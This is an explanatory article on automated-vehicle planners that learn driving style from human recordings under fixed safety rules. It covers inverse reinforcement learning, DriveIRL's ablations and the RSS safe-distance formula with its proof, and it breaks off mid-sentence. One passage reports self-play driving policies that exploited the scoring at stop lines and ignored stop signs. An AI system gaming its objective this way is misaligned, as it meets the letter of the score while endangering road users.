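# Learned driving style under fixed safety rules in automated vehicle planners

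## Why planners separate driving style from safety

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck in which a computer steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a journey. Engineers usually divide its software into three stages. Sensing turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a description of the surroundings. Planning determines what the vehicle will do next, and acting converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

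A planner receives the route and a description of the scene from the sensing stage, which includes the lanes, the free road surface, and the position, speed and heading of nearby road users. It produces a trajectory, a planned sequence of positions and speeds over the next few seconds, and replaces it many times a minute as the scene changes. Researchers call the vehicle the planner controls the ego vehicle.

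In most traffic scenes, the ego vehicle can take many different trajectories. It can close up behind a lorry or hang back, merge now or wait for the next gap. Passengers notice the difference, and other drivers misread a car that behaves oddly. Driving style is hard to write down as rules, so some developers have the planner learn it from demonstrations, which are recordings of human driving. The planner learns a style cost, a function that ranks trajectories by comfort and likeness to human driving. But the recorded drivers also speed and follow too closely, and a function that fits their driving well will fit those habits too. One solution is to add a rule layer, which is fixed, hand-written code that rejects or changes any trajectory it classifies as unsafe. The trajectories it allows at a given moment form the permitted set, and the planner uses the style cost to choose only among them.

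### Costs and hard constraints

A cost is a number assigned to a trajectory, and lower is better. (Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, uses rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.) Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that a driving objective must combine progress, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel use and the passenger's experience into one number. Combining them means that enough extra progress will outweigh some extra risk. A hard constraint prevents this trade-off by ruling out any trajectory that breaks it, however smooth or quick.

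*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) gives unsafe driving a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. Its reward covers stretches of 3.2 seconds and gives a flat −5 to any stretch in which the ego vehicle collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area. Suppose a cautious plan scores 4, and a bold plan scores 5 if it avoids a collision. If the bold plan has a collision probability q, its average return is 5(1 − q) − 5q, or 5 − 10q, which exceeds 4 whenever q is below 10%. A crash also rules out later reward, which lowers the break-even probability but does not eliminate it. Knox and colleagues recommend checking any driving objective by finding the gamble that scores the same as the safe option, then asking whether people would accept that level of risk. They applied this and seven other checks to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found flaws in nearly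 all of the papers.

Increasing the penalty for violating a requirement discourages violations, but a planner can still trade them for better task performance. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) notes that a penalty coefficient sets how much a requirement counts relative to the task, but not the level the requirement will reach. Developers then look for an acceptable coefficient by trial and error, and each attempt takes a full training run. For requirements that are not negotiable, the paper argues for solving the constrained problem itself.

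Planners usually treat comfort as a cost and safety as a constraint, but comfort can also be a constraint. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) describes a planner that, at every step, restricts the learned policy to steering choices that keep sideways jerk, the rate of change of sideways acceleration, within bounds. Comfort violations fell below 0.01%. The usual pairing therefore needs its own justification, and the best-known argument for it is ten years old.

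### The argument from rare accidents

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, set out the separation of driving style from safety in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016). They wanted a car that could negotiate with other drivers when merging, overtaking or giving way. They thought hand-coding every situation would produce a crude policy. Imitation alone was also unsuitable, because the same driver does different things in the same situation and small copying errors build up over time. They therefore turned to reinforcement learning, but they saw a danger in its aim of maximising an average score.

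Suppose a program learning to overtake scores between −1 and 1 on ordinary runs and −r on runs that end in an accident. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average score by p times r. When that product is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can average a higher score than a careful one. To keep the accident probability down to p, the designer must therefore make r much larger than 1/p.

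The variance of the score, which measures how widely it scatters from run to run, grows roughly as p times r squared, where p is the probability of an accident in a run and r is the penalty for one. With p = 10⁻⁹, the figure Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use, the penalty must be far above a billion for accidents to matter to the average score. A penalty of 10¹⁰ lowers the average by 10 points, but the variance is then 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰ = 10¹¹, a standard deviation of about 316,000 on a task whose ordinary scores differ by 2 at most. Estimating the average to within a tenth of a point would take something like 10¹³ runs, and the learning algorithm must also estimate the direction in which to change the policy. Subtracting a baseline from each score is a standard way to reduce variance, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

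Another, simpler obstacle is that accidents are rare. If the probability of an accident is p = 10⁻⁹ per run, a learner encounters its first one after a billion runs on average. At 25 seconds per run, as in the paper's merging task, that is about 790 years of driving. The paper concludes that hard constraints belong outside the learning process altogether.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua explained the 10⁻⁹ figure a year later, using a different unit, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and guessed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Confirming such a rate on the road would take around thirty billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting the count again.

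Part of this argument is now out of date. According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), the company now trains its driving policy by self-play, in which simulated road users learn by driving among one another, and generates billions of simulated hours overnight. By comparison, 790 years, or about seven million hours, is a small fraction of what it simulates in one night. Mobileye also injects rare dangerous events at high density, which raises p during training and so reduces the penalty the learner needs. But a simulator is not guaranteed to be realistic. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out in 2017, a simulator that matches reality for one driving policy may not match it for the next, because a new policy can provoke reactions that nobody modelled.

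The underlying worry persists in another form. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. If this scene occurs with probability p, a system that fails on it every time adds only about p to its expected loss, so training does little to correct the fault. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), they calculate for a simplified network that the number of training steps needed to learn a rare case grows as 1/p². The noise in this calculation comes from ordinary driving, where several choices are right but each recording shows only one. They propose finding and naming such rare scenarios, then concentrating training on them.

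These points are about how hard it is to get safety from an average score, but they don't guarantee that a hand-written constraint will be correct.

### Desires and the double merge

The 2016 design splits the driving policy into a learned function followed by a trajectory planner that is not learned. The learned function maps the scene to "Desires", which consist of a target speed, a lateral position, and a label for every other vehicle. The position is measured in lanes, so 2 is the centre of the second lane and 2.5 is the line between the second and third. The label is "give way", "take way" or "offset" (keep clear of its path). The planner converts the Desires into a cost function and searches for the trajectory that minimizes it while satisfying the hard constraints.

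A trajectory is ten points spaced a tenth of a second apart. The planner penalizes the squared difference between actual and desired speed at each step, and distance from the desired lateral position.

 

For a give-way vehicle, the planner finds where the two paths meet and applies a penalty of max(0, t + 0.5), where t is the ego vehicle's head start in seconds at the meeting point. If the other car gets there after 0.4 seconds and the ego vehicle after 0.6, then t is −0.2 and the penalty is 0.3. The penalty is zero if the ego vehicle arrives at least half a second after the other car. For a take-way vehicle, the sign of t flips. The planner takes a weighted sum of these penalties. The hard constraints are separate from this sum. They require every point of the trajectory to stay on the roadway and not come close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same time.

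The half-second margin is thus a term in the cost function, so the planner may reduce it to gain speed. The learned function also determines much more than comfort, including whether the vehicle goes first ("take way"). The hard constraint depends on a prediction of where other vehicles will be and on two thresholds, one for distance and one for time, whose values are not reported.

Their test case was the double merge, where vehicles enter a shared stretch of road from the left and the right, and some from each side must cross to the other before the stretch ends. The learned function works through a graph of small decisions. It decides whether to change lanes and, if so, whether to go, wait, or "push" by aiming at the lane marking. It then chooses a speed and assigns a label to each vehicle in turn. They first trained it to imitate human drivers, so it could pick up human habits, and then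 improved it through ten rounds of self-play. Because the simulator, the planner and the data were proprietary, they asked readers to treat the result as "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment". They offered videos but no collision counts or comparisons with other methods, so the case for separating driving style from safety rested on their argument.

### The split in current vehicles

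Several companies now build similar systems. In January 2026 Mobileye still placed safety-critical control under formal safety layers. NVIDIA supplies the Mercedes-Benz CLA with an end-to-end driving stack, which learns the whole task from data, and runs a classical safety stack in parallel. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories from a generative model. Its rules may not be purely hand-written, since Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the layer "AI-based", but it does check plans against hard physical limits and traffic laws.

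Other developers doubt that the split is necessary. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies going further towards end-to-end networks. A Waymo vice president told Axios that such systems alone did not meet Waymo's safety bar. Axios noted that Waymo has a commercial interest in that bar.

Another approach uses less human data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained policies with a minimal reward for reaching the goal safely, plus 30 minutes of human demonstrations to keep the driving recognisably human. Removing human data entirely does not prevent bad driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that policies trained without it exploited the scoring at traffic-light stop lines, disregarded stop signs and relied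 too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Those faults came from misspecification, a gap between what an objective rewards or allows and what its designers want, which can also occur in hand-written rules.

### Containment and relocation

The containment claim is that bad habits in the style cost cannot cause unsafe driving, because the rule layer blocks them. Shashua (2018), in *If You Can Drive in Jerusalem You Can Drive (Almost) Anywhere*, made a version of this claim when Mobileye began testing its fleet. One system, trained for an assertive and human-like style, proposes actions. Another rejects any that violate Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's formal rules for safe distances and for how to respond when a distance is breached. The aim was to drive like a human "but without making human errors". In its account of its safety method, Mobileye sets a target of "zero events"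 for driving policy, meaning no accidents caused by the vehicle's own decisions.

In its strongest form, the claim is that no style cost affects safety while the rules stay fixed, even one learned from the worst drivers. If so, changing only the style cost should not change the rate of accidents that the ego vehicle causes. Testing this requires a measure of harm that is independent of the rules. If "unsafe" just means "outside the permitted set", the claim is true by definition, however many accidents the vehicle causes.

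The relocation claim is that the split only moves misspecification from the learned cost to the rules and their numbers. Some of the best support comes from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who invented RSS. They acknowledge that their safe distance depends on assumptions such as how hard the car in front can brake. If it brakes harder than assumed, the proof fails and there may be an accident. If the rule assumes unlimited braking, the ego vehicle must treat every car ahead as if it were stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the values. Mobileye also accepts that a "safer" driving policy is not always a "better" one, since nobody drives past a row of parked cars at the safest possible speed.

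The strongest version of the relocation objection adds that the style cost will push the planner towards the rule's mistakes. The planner chooses the lowest-cost driving that the rule permits. If the style cost favours risky driving, that choice lies at the edge of the permitted set, where an error in the rule does the most damage. Researchers can test this objection by keeping the style cost fixed and varying the rule's numbers across the range that competent engineers would defend. If harm and traffic flow vary as much as they once did with the choice of demonstrations, the problem has moved. The rules have reduced the problem if a broad range of values gives driving that is both safe and usable.

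A driver who follows too closely might leave 24 metres at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). His headway, which is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed, is then 0.8 seconds. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) notes that new drivers learn to leave two to three seconds, which is 60 to 90 metres at this speed. A style cost learned from this driver is lowest at around 24 metres, but the rule layer might require 50.

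If containment holds, the ego vehicle keeps the 50-metre gap the rule requires, and the learned habit of following more closely does no harm. The gap would still be 50 metres if the recordings came from someone who preferred 15. If relocation holds, the problem is now the choice of 50 metres as the minimum, because a planner with this style cost will never choose to leave more. A 20-metre rule would allow the habit without a single intervention (an occasion on which the rule layer overrides the learned choice). If the minimum were 90 metres, other drivers would probably keep moving into the gap.

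A second style cost, trained on cautious drivers who leave 70 metres, could run under the same 50-metre rule. Both vehicles would always obey the rule, but if the car ahead braked harder than the rule assumes, the cautious vehicle would have 20 metres beyond the required gap, while the one trained on a tailgater would have no extra distance.

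## Learning a style cost from human driving

The same training program, run on recordings of different drivers, can produce one planner that aims for a 24-metre gap and another that aims for 70 metres. The classic method is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with recorded driving and searches for a reward that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for driving that earns a given reward. A high reward corresponds to a low style cost.

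The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inferring a reward from behaviour an ill-posed problem, because several rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. A driver who follows at 0.8 seconds may be in a hurry, may want to stop others from cutting in, or may feel comfortable at that distance. All three explanations predict the same gap on a busy, dry motorway but different gaps in heavy rain, so recordings made in dry weather can't show which one is right.

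### From recordings to a reward

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed a version that gives every possible course of action a probability. Better-rewarded actions are more likely, but none is impossible, so an occasional lapse by the driver does not ruin the fit. This mattered because real driving data are "inherently noisy and imperfect", as Ziebart and colleagues wrote.

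For a trajectory planner, the method has four steps. Engineers collect demonstrations. For each recorded moment, software generates a set of candidate trajectories that the car could have taken. It then computes features for each candidate, which are numbers such as the shortest headway or the highest jerk. Finally, a training program adjusts the reward, which is a function of those features, until the human's choice is probable under this formula:

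P(trajectory) = exp(r) / sum of exp(r) over all candidates

Here r is the reward of a trajectory. Suppose three candidates follow the car ahead at gaps of 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 seconds, and their rewards are −1, −2 and −3. The exponentials of these rewards are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which add up to 0.553. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of what the human did. It is 0.41 if the human followed closely and 2.41 if the human hung back at 2.4 seconds. In the second case, the training program will raise the reward of hanging back and lower the other two. Only differences between rewards matter, since adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged.

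When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the best fit makes the model's average of each feature equal the average in the recordings, whether or not that average is safe. In the example, the model's average headway is 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 1.6 + 0.09 × 2.4, or about 1.14 seconds, so these rewards best fit drivers who average 1.14 seconds. For drivers who average 1.6 seconds, the best fit would give all three candidates the same reward.

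On the road, the planner takes the trajectory with the highest reward rather than sampling from these probabilities. So if the recorded drivers made a choice two-thirds of the time, the ego vehicle makes it every time the situation recurs. If a rule layer forbids the 0.8-second candidate, the planner takes the 1.6-second one, because the order of the remaining candidates has not changed.

### DriveIRL's data and scorer

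Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, put this method on public roads in 2022. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner named DriveIRL that drove in traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. Its demonstrations came from skilled drivers of Motional's own vehicles. After filtering, the data held 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds each, or about 556 hours. The team removed scenes with lane changes because they mainly wanted good car-following.

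In a typical scene, DriveIRL generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories. Each holds a constant acceleration, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², along a path that returns to the centre of the lane. A hand-written safety filter can discard some, and a learned scorer ranks the rest.

The scorer processes each of six features with a small network, then uses a further layer to let the features influence one another. The reward is a weighted sum of the six resulting scores. The scorer has about 88,700 adjustable parameters, which is very few for a neural network. The features need to interact because a 10-metre gap that is ample at walking pace is short at 50 km/h. When Phan-Minh and colleagues prevented the features from influencing one another, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.018.

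They also retrained the scorer six times, leaving out a different feature each time:

| Feature left out | What the feature measures | Collision rate | Tailgating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Time to collision | Seconds until the ego vehicle would hit a road user on its predicted path, up to 4 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Car-following information | Distance to the road user ahead, and the speeds of both | 0.004 | 0.035 |
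| Maximum jerk | Highest jerk along the trajectory | 0.001 | 0.029 |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | Highest sideways acceleration along the trajectory | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Past coupling | The last second of motion joined to the planned motion | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Speed limit | Speed relative to the limit, and whether it exceeds the limit | 0.002 | 0.028 |

These rates come from 1,000 simulated ten-second scenes, in which the other vehicles replay their recorded movements and do not react. A collision rate of 0.001 is a single scene, so the difference between 0.001 and 0.005 may be chance, but the effect of removing time to collision is too large to be chance. "Tailgating" here means coming within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead. At 10 m/s that is a headway of 0.15 seconds, so ordinary close following does not count as tailgating.

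Phan-Minh and colleagues also made well-predicted scenes count for less by multiplying each scene's loss by (1 − P)², where P is the probability of the correct answer. In the three-candidate example, the plain formula gives a driver who hangs back about 6 times as much loss as one who follows closely, and the adjusted formula gives about 44 times as much. The adjustment helped with manoeuvres that are rare on a long straight road. On right turns, it reduced the gap between DriveIRL's driving and the human's from 5.76 to 4.50 on a combined measure of position and heading. But the multiplier doesn't distinguish rare scenes from rare lapses of judgement, so it gives extra weight to both.

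### A safety rule in the training data

DriveIRL uses the candidate closest to the human's trajectory as the correct answer, because the scorer will only have candidates to choose from. Using the exact human trajectory instead cut the comfort score from 0.840 to 0.553.

Before picking the closest candidate, the training program throws out any that might be unsafe. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes Motional's successor to DriveIRL, states that a candidate cannot be the correct answer if it collides with the path that another road user went on to take. When Phan-Minh and colleagues left possibly unsafe trajectories among the training targets, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.036, and tailgating rose from 0.015 to 0.049. The run-time safety filter was off in both cases, so the difference comes from training alone.

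The unsafe targets probably came from the approximation rather than from bad driving, since the recorded experts scored zero for both collisions and tailgating when the team replayed their trajectories. If a driver brakes gently and then harder, the nearest constant-acceleration candidate may match the average position well but still hit the car ahead. The exclusion step removes such errors, but it would not remove a demonstration of following 0.8 seconds behind another car, because no collision occurs.

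A safety rule has thus shaped the style cost before any rule layer acts. This complicates any test that swaps style costs under fixed rules to check the containment claim. Even with its run-time filter switched off, a DriveIRL scorer has learned from targets that a rule selected, so if it drives safely, that is partly due to the rule. If the criterion for "possibly unsafe" is wrong, the error enters the style cost, where a reviewer who inspects only the rule layer will not find it.

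Another of the team's experiments shows that a learned planner can drive badly without having copied bad driving from its demonstrations. During training, the team randomly shifts the ego vehicle's starting position, heading and speed so that the scorer learns to recover from small errors. Without these shifts, tailgating rose to 0.055, more than with the unsafe targets. The demonstrations were the same, so the extra tailgating came from the scorer's poor handling of situations that the skilled drivers in the demonstrations never got into.

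### How human habits get into the cost

In a small experiment, a demonstrator's harmless habit became part of the learned reward. Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, recorded 90 demonstrations on a simulated three-lane highway and used distance readings from sensors around the car as features. For one side sensor, the learned reward was highest at the shortest distance, so the program was rewarded for being right beside an obstacle. The obstacle was the highway wall, and the demonstrator had liked to drive in the lane next to it. The fit could not distinguish a liking for walls from a liking for the outside lane.

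Short headways enter a learned style cost just as easily, because nearly every style cost includes the gap or a similar measure. Skilled demonstrators reduce this problem but don't remove it. In 6.2% of DriveIRL's scenes, the headway fell below 1.7 seconds, which is less than new drivers are taught to leave. Data from ordinary traffic offers less protection. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fitted rewards to trajectories recorded on US Highway 101 between 7:50 and 8:05 a.m. The data set covers nearly 3,000 vehicles, and nobody had selected their drivers for skill.

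The fit also determines how much safety the planner trades for other goals. In *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020) learned the weights of a cost function by matching the planner's trajectories as closely as possible to those of human drivers on crowded motorways in Beijing. The function had terms for acceleration and jerk, lost speed, the appeal of each lane, and closeness to other vehicles. Because closeness was a cost rather than a hard constraint, the recorded drivers determined how much closer the planner would get to other vehicles for a given gain in speed.

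A planner can learn to speed with the flow of traffic even when its cost includes the speed limit. DriveIRL's speed-limit feature measures how far the ego vehicle is above or below the limit, but the demonstrations determine whether being above it raises or lowers the reward. The measured effect on speeding is unclear. Tomov and colleagues compared a hand-written search with the same search plus a learned scorer. On an index where 0 means no speeding and 1 means a lot, adding the scorer reduced speeding from 0.28 to 0.20. In a more detailed simulator, it increased the average time above the limit from 3.81 to 5.01 seconds per run. They had also weighted speed errors five times as heavily as before in training, to make the car match its expert's speeds more closely. If the expert drove fast, the same weighting would make the car copy the speeding more closely too.

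A learned cost can also record other habits as a preference for comfort. Sideways acceleration in a bend is the square of the speed divided by the radius. At 8 m/s, a bend with a 16-metre radius gives 4 m/s², and a driver who cuts the corner and widens the radius to 20 metres reduces this to 3.2 m/s². If the cost has a feature for sideways acceleration but none for lane position, training would attribute the corner-cutting to a preference for a smooth ride. The same can happen with rolling stops, because a driver who crosses the line at walking pace brakes less than one who stops. DriveIRL has no feature for stop signs, so its scorer could represent that habit only as a preference for smoothness or for keeping moving.

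DriveIRL cannot learn to cut corners because all its candidate trajectories return to the centre of the lane. The choice of candidates therefore acts as another unwritten rule, which prevents some habits but also some good driving, such as moving over to give a cyclist more room.

Removing a feature is a less reliable way to keep the scorer from learning a habit. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed the car-following feature, tailgating more than doubled, from 0.015 to 0.035. Withholding the distance to the car ahead may make it harder for the scorer to learn a preference for short gaps, but it also left the scorer with less information for ranking a dangerous gap below a safe one.

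### Putting more safety into the training

More recent work tries to learn a cost that separates bad alternatives from acceptable ones. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) note that imitation based on distance from the expert's trajectory can rate a safe alternative and a collision equally if they are equally far away. They therefore require every candidate to have a higher cost than the expert's trajectory, by a margin that grows with distance from it and jumps if the candidate collides or leaves the road.

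Suppose the expert's trajectory costs 1.0 and a nearby candidate costs 1.2. If the candidate is safe and its margin is 0.1, training leaves its cost unchanged. If it collides and its margin is 0.5, its cost is 0.3 too low, and training raises it. This teaches the planner to penalize collisions, but the human trajectory remains the reference point. If the expert follows the car ahead at 0.8 seconds, a candidate that follows at two seconds departs from the expert's trajectory, so it must cost more. The added safety term does not correct the expert's habit of following closely.

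A driving log records one trajectory per scene and does not show how good the alternatives would have been. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) generates many smooth variations of the recorded trajectory, simulates each against the logged traffic and scores its quality. The best variations become extra training targets, so a longer gap than the human driver left can count as good driving. The scorer is trained on the full range of variations, from good to bad.

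*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trains its scorer by reinforcement learning, without any human trajectories. According to the paper, most scorers still rely heavily on imitation, even those that also learn from rule-based measures.

Both methods make the learned cost depend less on a driver's habits and more on the choices of whoever wrote the quality score or the reward. If the score gives full marks to any gap that avoids a collision in the simulator, tailgating without a collision will score as well as following at a safe distance. The relocation claim also applies here, one stage before the rule layer.

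### Where style and risk overlap

Some quantities are matters of both style and safety, although the division of labour assumes the two are separate. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s when the car ahead slows abruptly to 20 m/s. If the ego vehicle brakes gently, at 1.5 m/s², the gap shrinks by 33 metres before the speeds match. At 4 m/s², it shrinks by 12.5 metres. A driver who keeps a 24-metre gap would have to brake harder than 1.5 m/s² to avoid a collision. A planner therefore cannot offer a passenger both smooth braking and close following.

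Work on personalised driving runs into this overlap because it aims to reproduce differences between drivers. In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 30,000 recorded scenes as aggressive, normal or conservative, using cues including speed, acceleration and distance to other vehicles. Their benchmark accepts a different time to collision for each style, on the grounds that drivers tolerate different levels of risk. They then trained a planner that takes the style as an input, and ran it on the same scenes with the style fixed.

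With the aggressive setting, the planner scored 97.38 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, compared with 98.23 with the conservative one. The aggressive setting's shortfall from 100 was therefore about 50% larger. For time to collision, the planner scored 92.01 with the aggressive setting and 94.98 with the conservative one. No rule layer intervened, so these differences directly measure how the style setting changed the risk.

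The labels are open to doubt. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that the median speed in StyleDrive's "conservative" scenes was 0.45 m/s, and that the car was almost stationary in 77.5% of them. The conservative setting may partly mean "drive as if in a queue". That would still reduce collisions, but it would be weaker evidence of how cautious people drive.

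Zheng and colleagues divided driving style into how hard the vehicle accelerates, brakes and jerks, and how close it comes to other road users in distance and time. They compared 15 planning programs and the human record, treating each as a driver. Differences between drivers accounted for 46% of the variation in sideways jerk, but only 0.5% of the variation in average speed, which depended on the road and the traffic. The speed result is weak evidence about human speeding, since all but one of these drivers were programs.

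They then built a planner with an adjustable style. Turning one style up from zero to full strength raised the harshness of its driving from 0.47 to 3.24, on a scale where 0 is the human record, while the no-collision score rose from 98.8 to 99.5. This is the best evidence so far that part of style can vary without affecting safety. However, the planner generates 16 candidates, and a separate selector picks one using the map and a forecast of other vehicles' movements, so the good safety scores reflect both the style and the selector.

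Closeness proved much harder to adjust. All six planners that Zheng and colleagues imitated left more room than the recorded human drivers did, but every imitation left less. The test scenes were mostly open road with little interaction, and the team does not settle whether closeness can be controlled separately from harshness. Closeness matters more than harshness for a style cost under a safety rule.

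Drivers differ in the safety margin they keep. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Like Yourself*, had 50 people drive the same simulated routes repeatedly with a steering wheel and pedals, for 55 hours in total. On highways, time to collision was among the measures that varied most between drivers. A planner that copies a driver's style on such measures also copies the driver's safety margin.

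Current methods reproduce an individual's driving style only weakly. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, two drives by the same person scored 0.941 and drives by two different people scored 0.681. Fine-tuning the planner on a particular driver raised its similarity to that driver from 0.665 to 0.680. In a separate comparison of training methods, inverse reinforcement learning had the lowest similarity, at 0.659, and the team's own method had the highest, at 0.706. Personalisation did not make the planner less competent overall. Its driving score rose from 58.2 to 70.1, and its success rate fell from 98.9% to 98.4%. But these are averages over all the drivers, so a planner could have become riskier by copying a riskier driver without this showing in the results.

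Some designs let the passenger choose the driving style. *STAGE* (2026) learns style as a single continuous value, which the user sets. In *Drive My Way* (2026), an instruction in conversational language adjusts the settings of a reward that sums safety, efficiency and comfort. When safety is a term in that sum, a passenger who asks for a faster ride may also change how much risk the planner accepts to provide it.

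## Writing the rule as a safe distance

If the style cost determines how much risk a planner accepts, the rule layer needs a limit that holds regardless of the style cost. Time to collision, the measure that did most to stop DriveIRL's scorer from crashing, is a poor choice for car-following. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of a car driving at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s. The gap closes by one centimetre a second, so an emergency brake that acts two seconds before a collision would stay off until the cars were two centimetres apart. Time to collision assumes that both cars keep their current speeds, but drivers leave a gap because the car ahead might brake.

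Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) calculates how large that gap must be. Its starting point is the duty of care in tort law, the law on compensation for harm, which requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. RSS cannot require absolute safety, because a car on a busy motorway can't stop the vehicles around it from driving into it. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remarked in 2017, the only way to avoid that position is to stay in the parking lot. They wanted rules that match people's idea of careful driving, let a car make progress in traffic, and allow engineers to prove that it complies. They began with five common-sense rules:

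1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

### The minimum gap

Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car in a single lane, and the car ahead brakes as hard as the rule assumes any car will. The ego vehicle needs a moment to respond and, in the worst case, is speeding up during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. The minimum gap is the distance the ego vehicle covers in all this, minus the distance the car ahead covers while stopping:

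minimum gap = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, u is the speed of the car ahead, ρ is the response time, and a is the ego vehicle's highest acceleration during that time. The ego vehicle then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at B or less. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

In this example, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the ego vehicle covers 15 metres at its original speed plus 0.25 metres from accelerating, and reaches 31 m/s. It then needs 31²/8, or 120.1 metres, to stop. The car ahead stops in 30²/16, or 56.3 metres. The minimum gap is therefore about 79 metres, a headway of 2.6 seconds.

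The tailgater's 24 metres is less than a third of the 79-metre safe distance. If the car ahead braked at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle responded as the formula assumes, the ego vehicle would hit it in just under three seconds, at a relative speed of about 14 m/s. But if the ego vehicle also braked at 8 m/s², it would stop 5 metres behind the other car, so most of the 79 metres allows for gentler braking.

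Published accounts disagree about what the ego vehicle's braking figure means. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, defines it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, define it as the least braking the car can be relied on to deliver in a panic stop. Under Hasuo's definition, the safety rule includes a judgement about comfort, although the style cost was supposed to handle comfort. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the formula's parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

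### The proper response and its proof

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the minimum. The ego vehicle must then make the "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is standing still and the gap is too small, it must not set off.

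The proof that a car which always responds in this way never hits the car ahead is an induction. It shows that the ego vehicle gets from each safe moment to the next without a collision:

- The ego vehicle starts at rest and may not set off until the gap is safe, so its first moment of driving is safe.
- From any safe moment, the gap may stay safe for the rest of the drive. In that case there is no collision, because the gap would have to fall below the minimum before it reached zero.
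- Otherwise, there is a first moment when the gap reaches the limit. At that moment the ego vehicle still has the distance that the formula allows for the worst case. If it makes the proper response, it will either regain a safe gap or stop before reaching the car ahead.
- If it regains a safe gap, the argument starts again from there. If it stops, it waits until the gap is safe before setting off, and the argument starts again then.

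The formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop, so the proof must also rule out a collision before then. Hasuo does this by tracking the difference in their speeds. The ego vehicle brakes more gently than the car ahead (b is less than B), so once it is faster, it stays faster until the car ahead has stopped. The gap may grow at first, but once it starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the ego vehicle stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the ego vehicle stops.

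This step fails if the ego vehicle is assumed to brake harder than the car ahead. Suppose b is 8 m/s² and B is 6 m/s², with everything else as before. The formula then gives a minimum gap of 0.3 metres, because the ego vehicle's shorter braking distance nearly makes up for its delay in braking. But the ego vehicle gains 5 metres on the car ahead before their speeds match, so it would hit that car even though its calculated stopping point is behind the other car's. Koopman and colleagues found this flaw and added a second calculation for such cases, which gives the correct minimum of 5 metres.

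The 2017 proof includes the condition that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, but this condition is missing from the formula and the definition it rests on. The same paper suggests a higher braking figure for robotic cars because they can brake better than a typical human driver. An engineer who followed that advice and used the formula alone could choose numbers that the proof doesn't cover.

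The other assumptions enter at different points:

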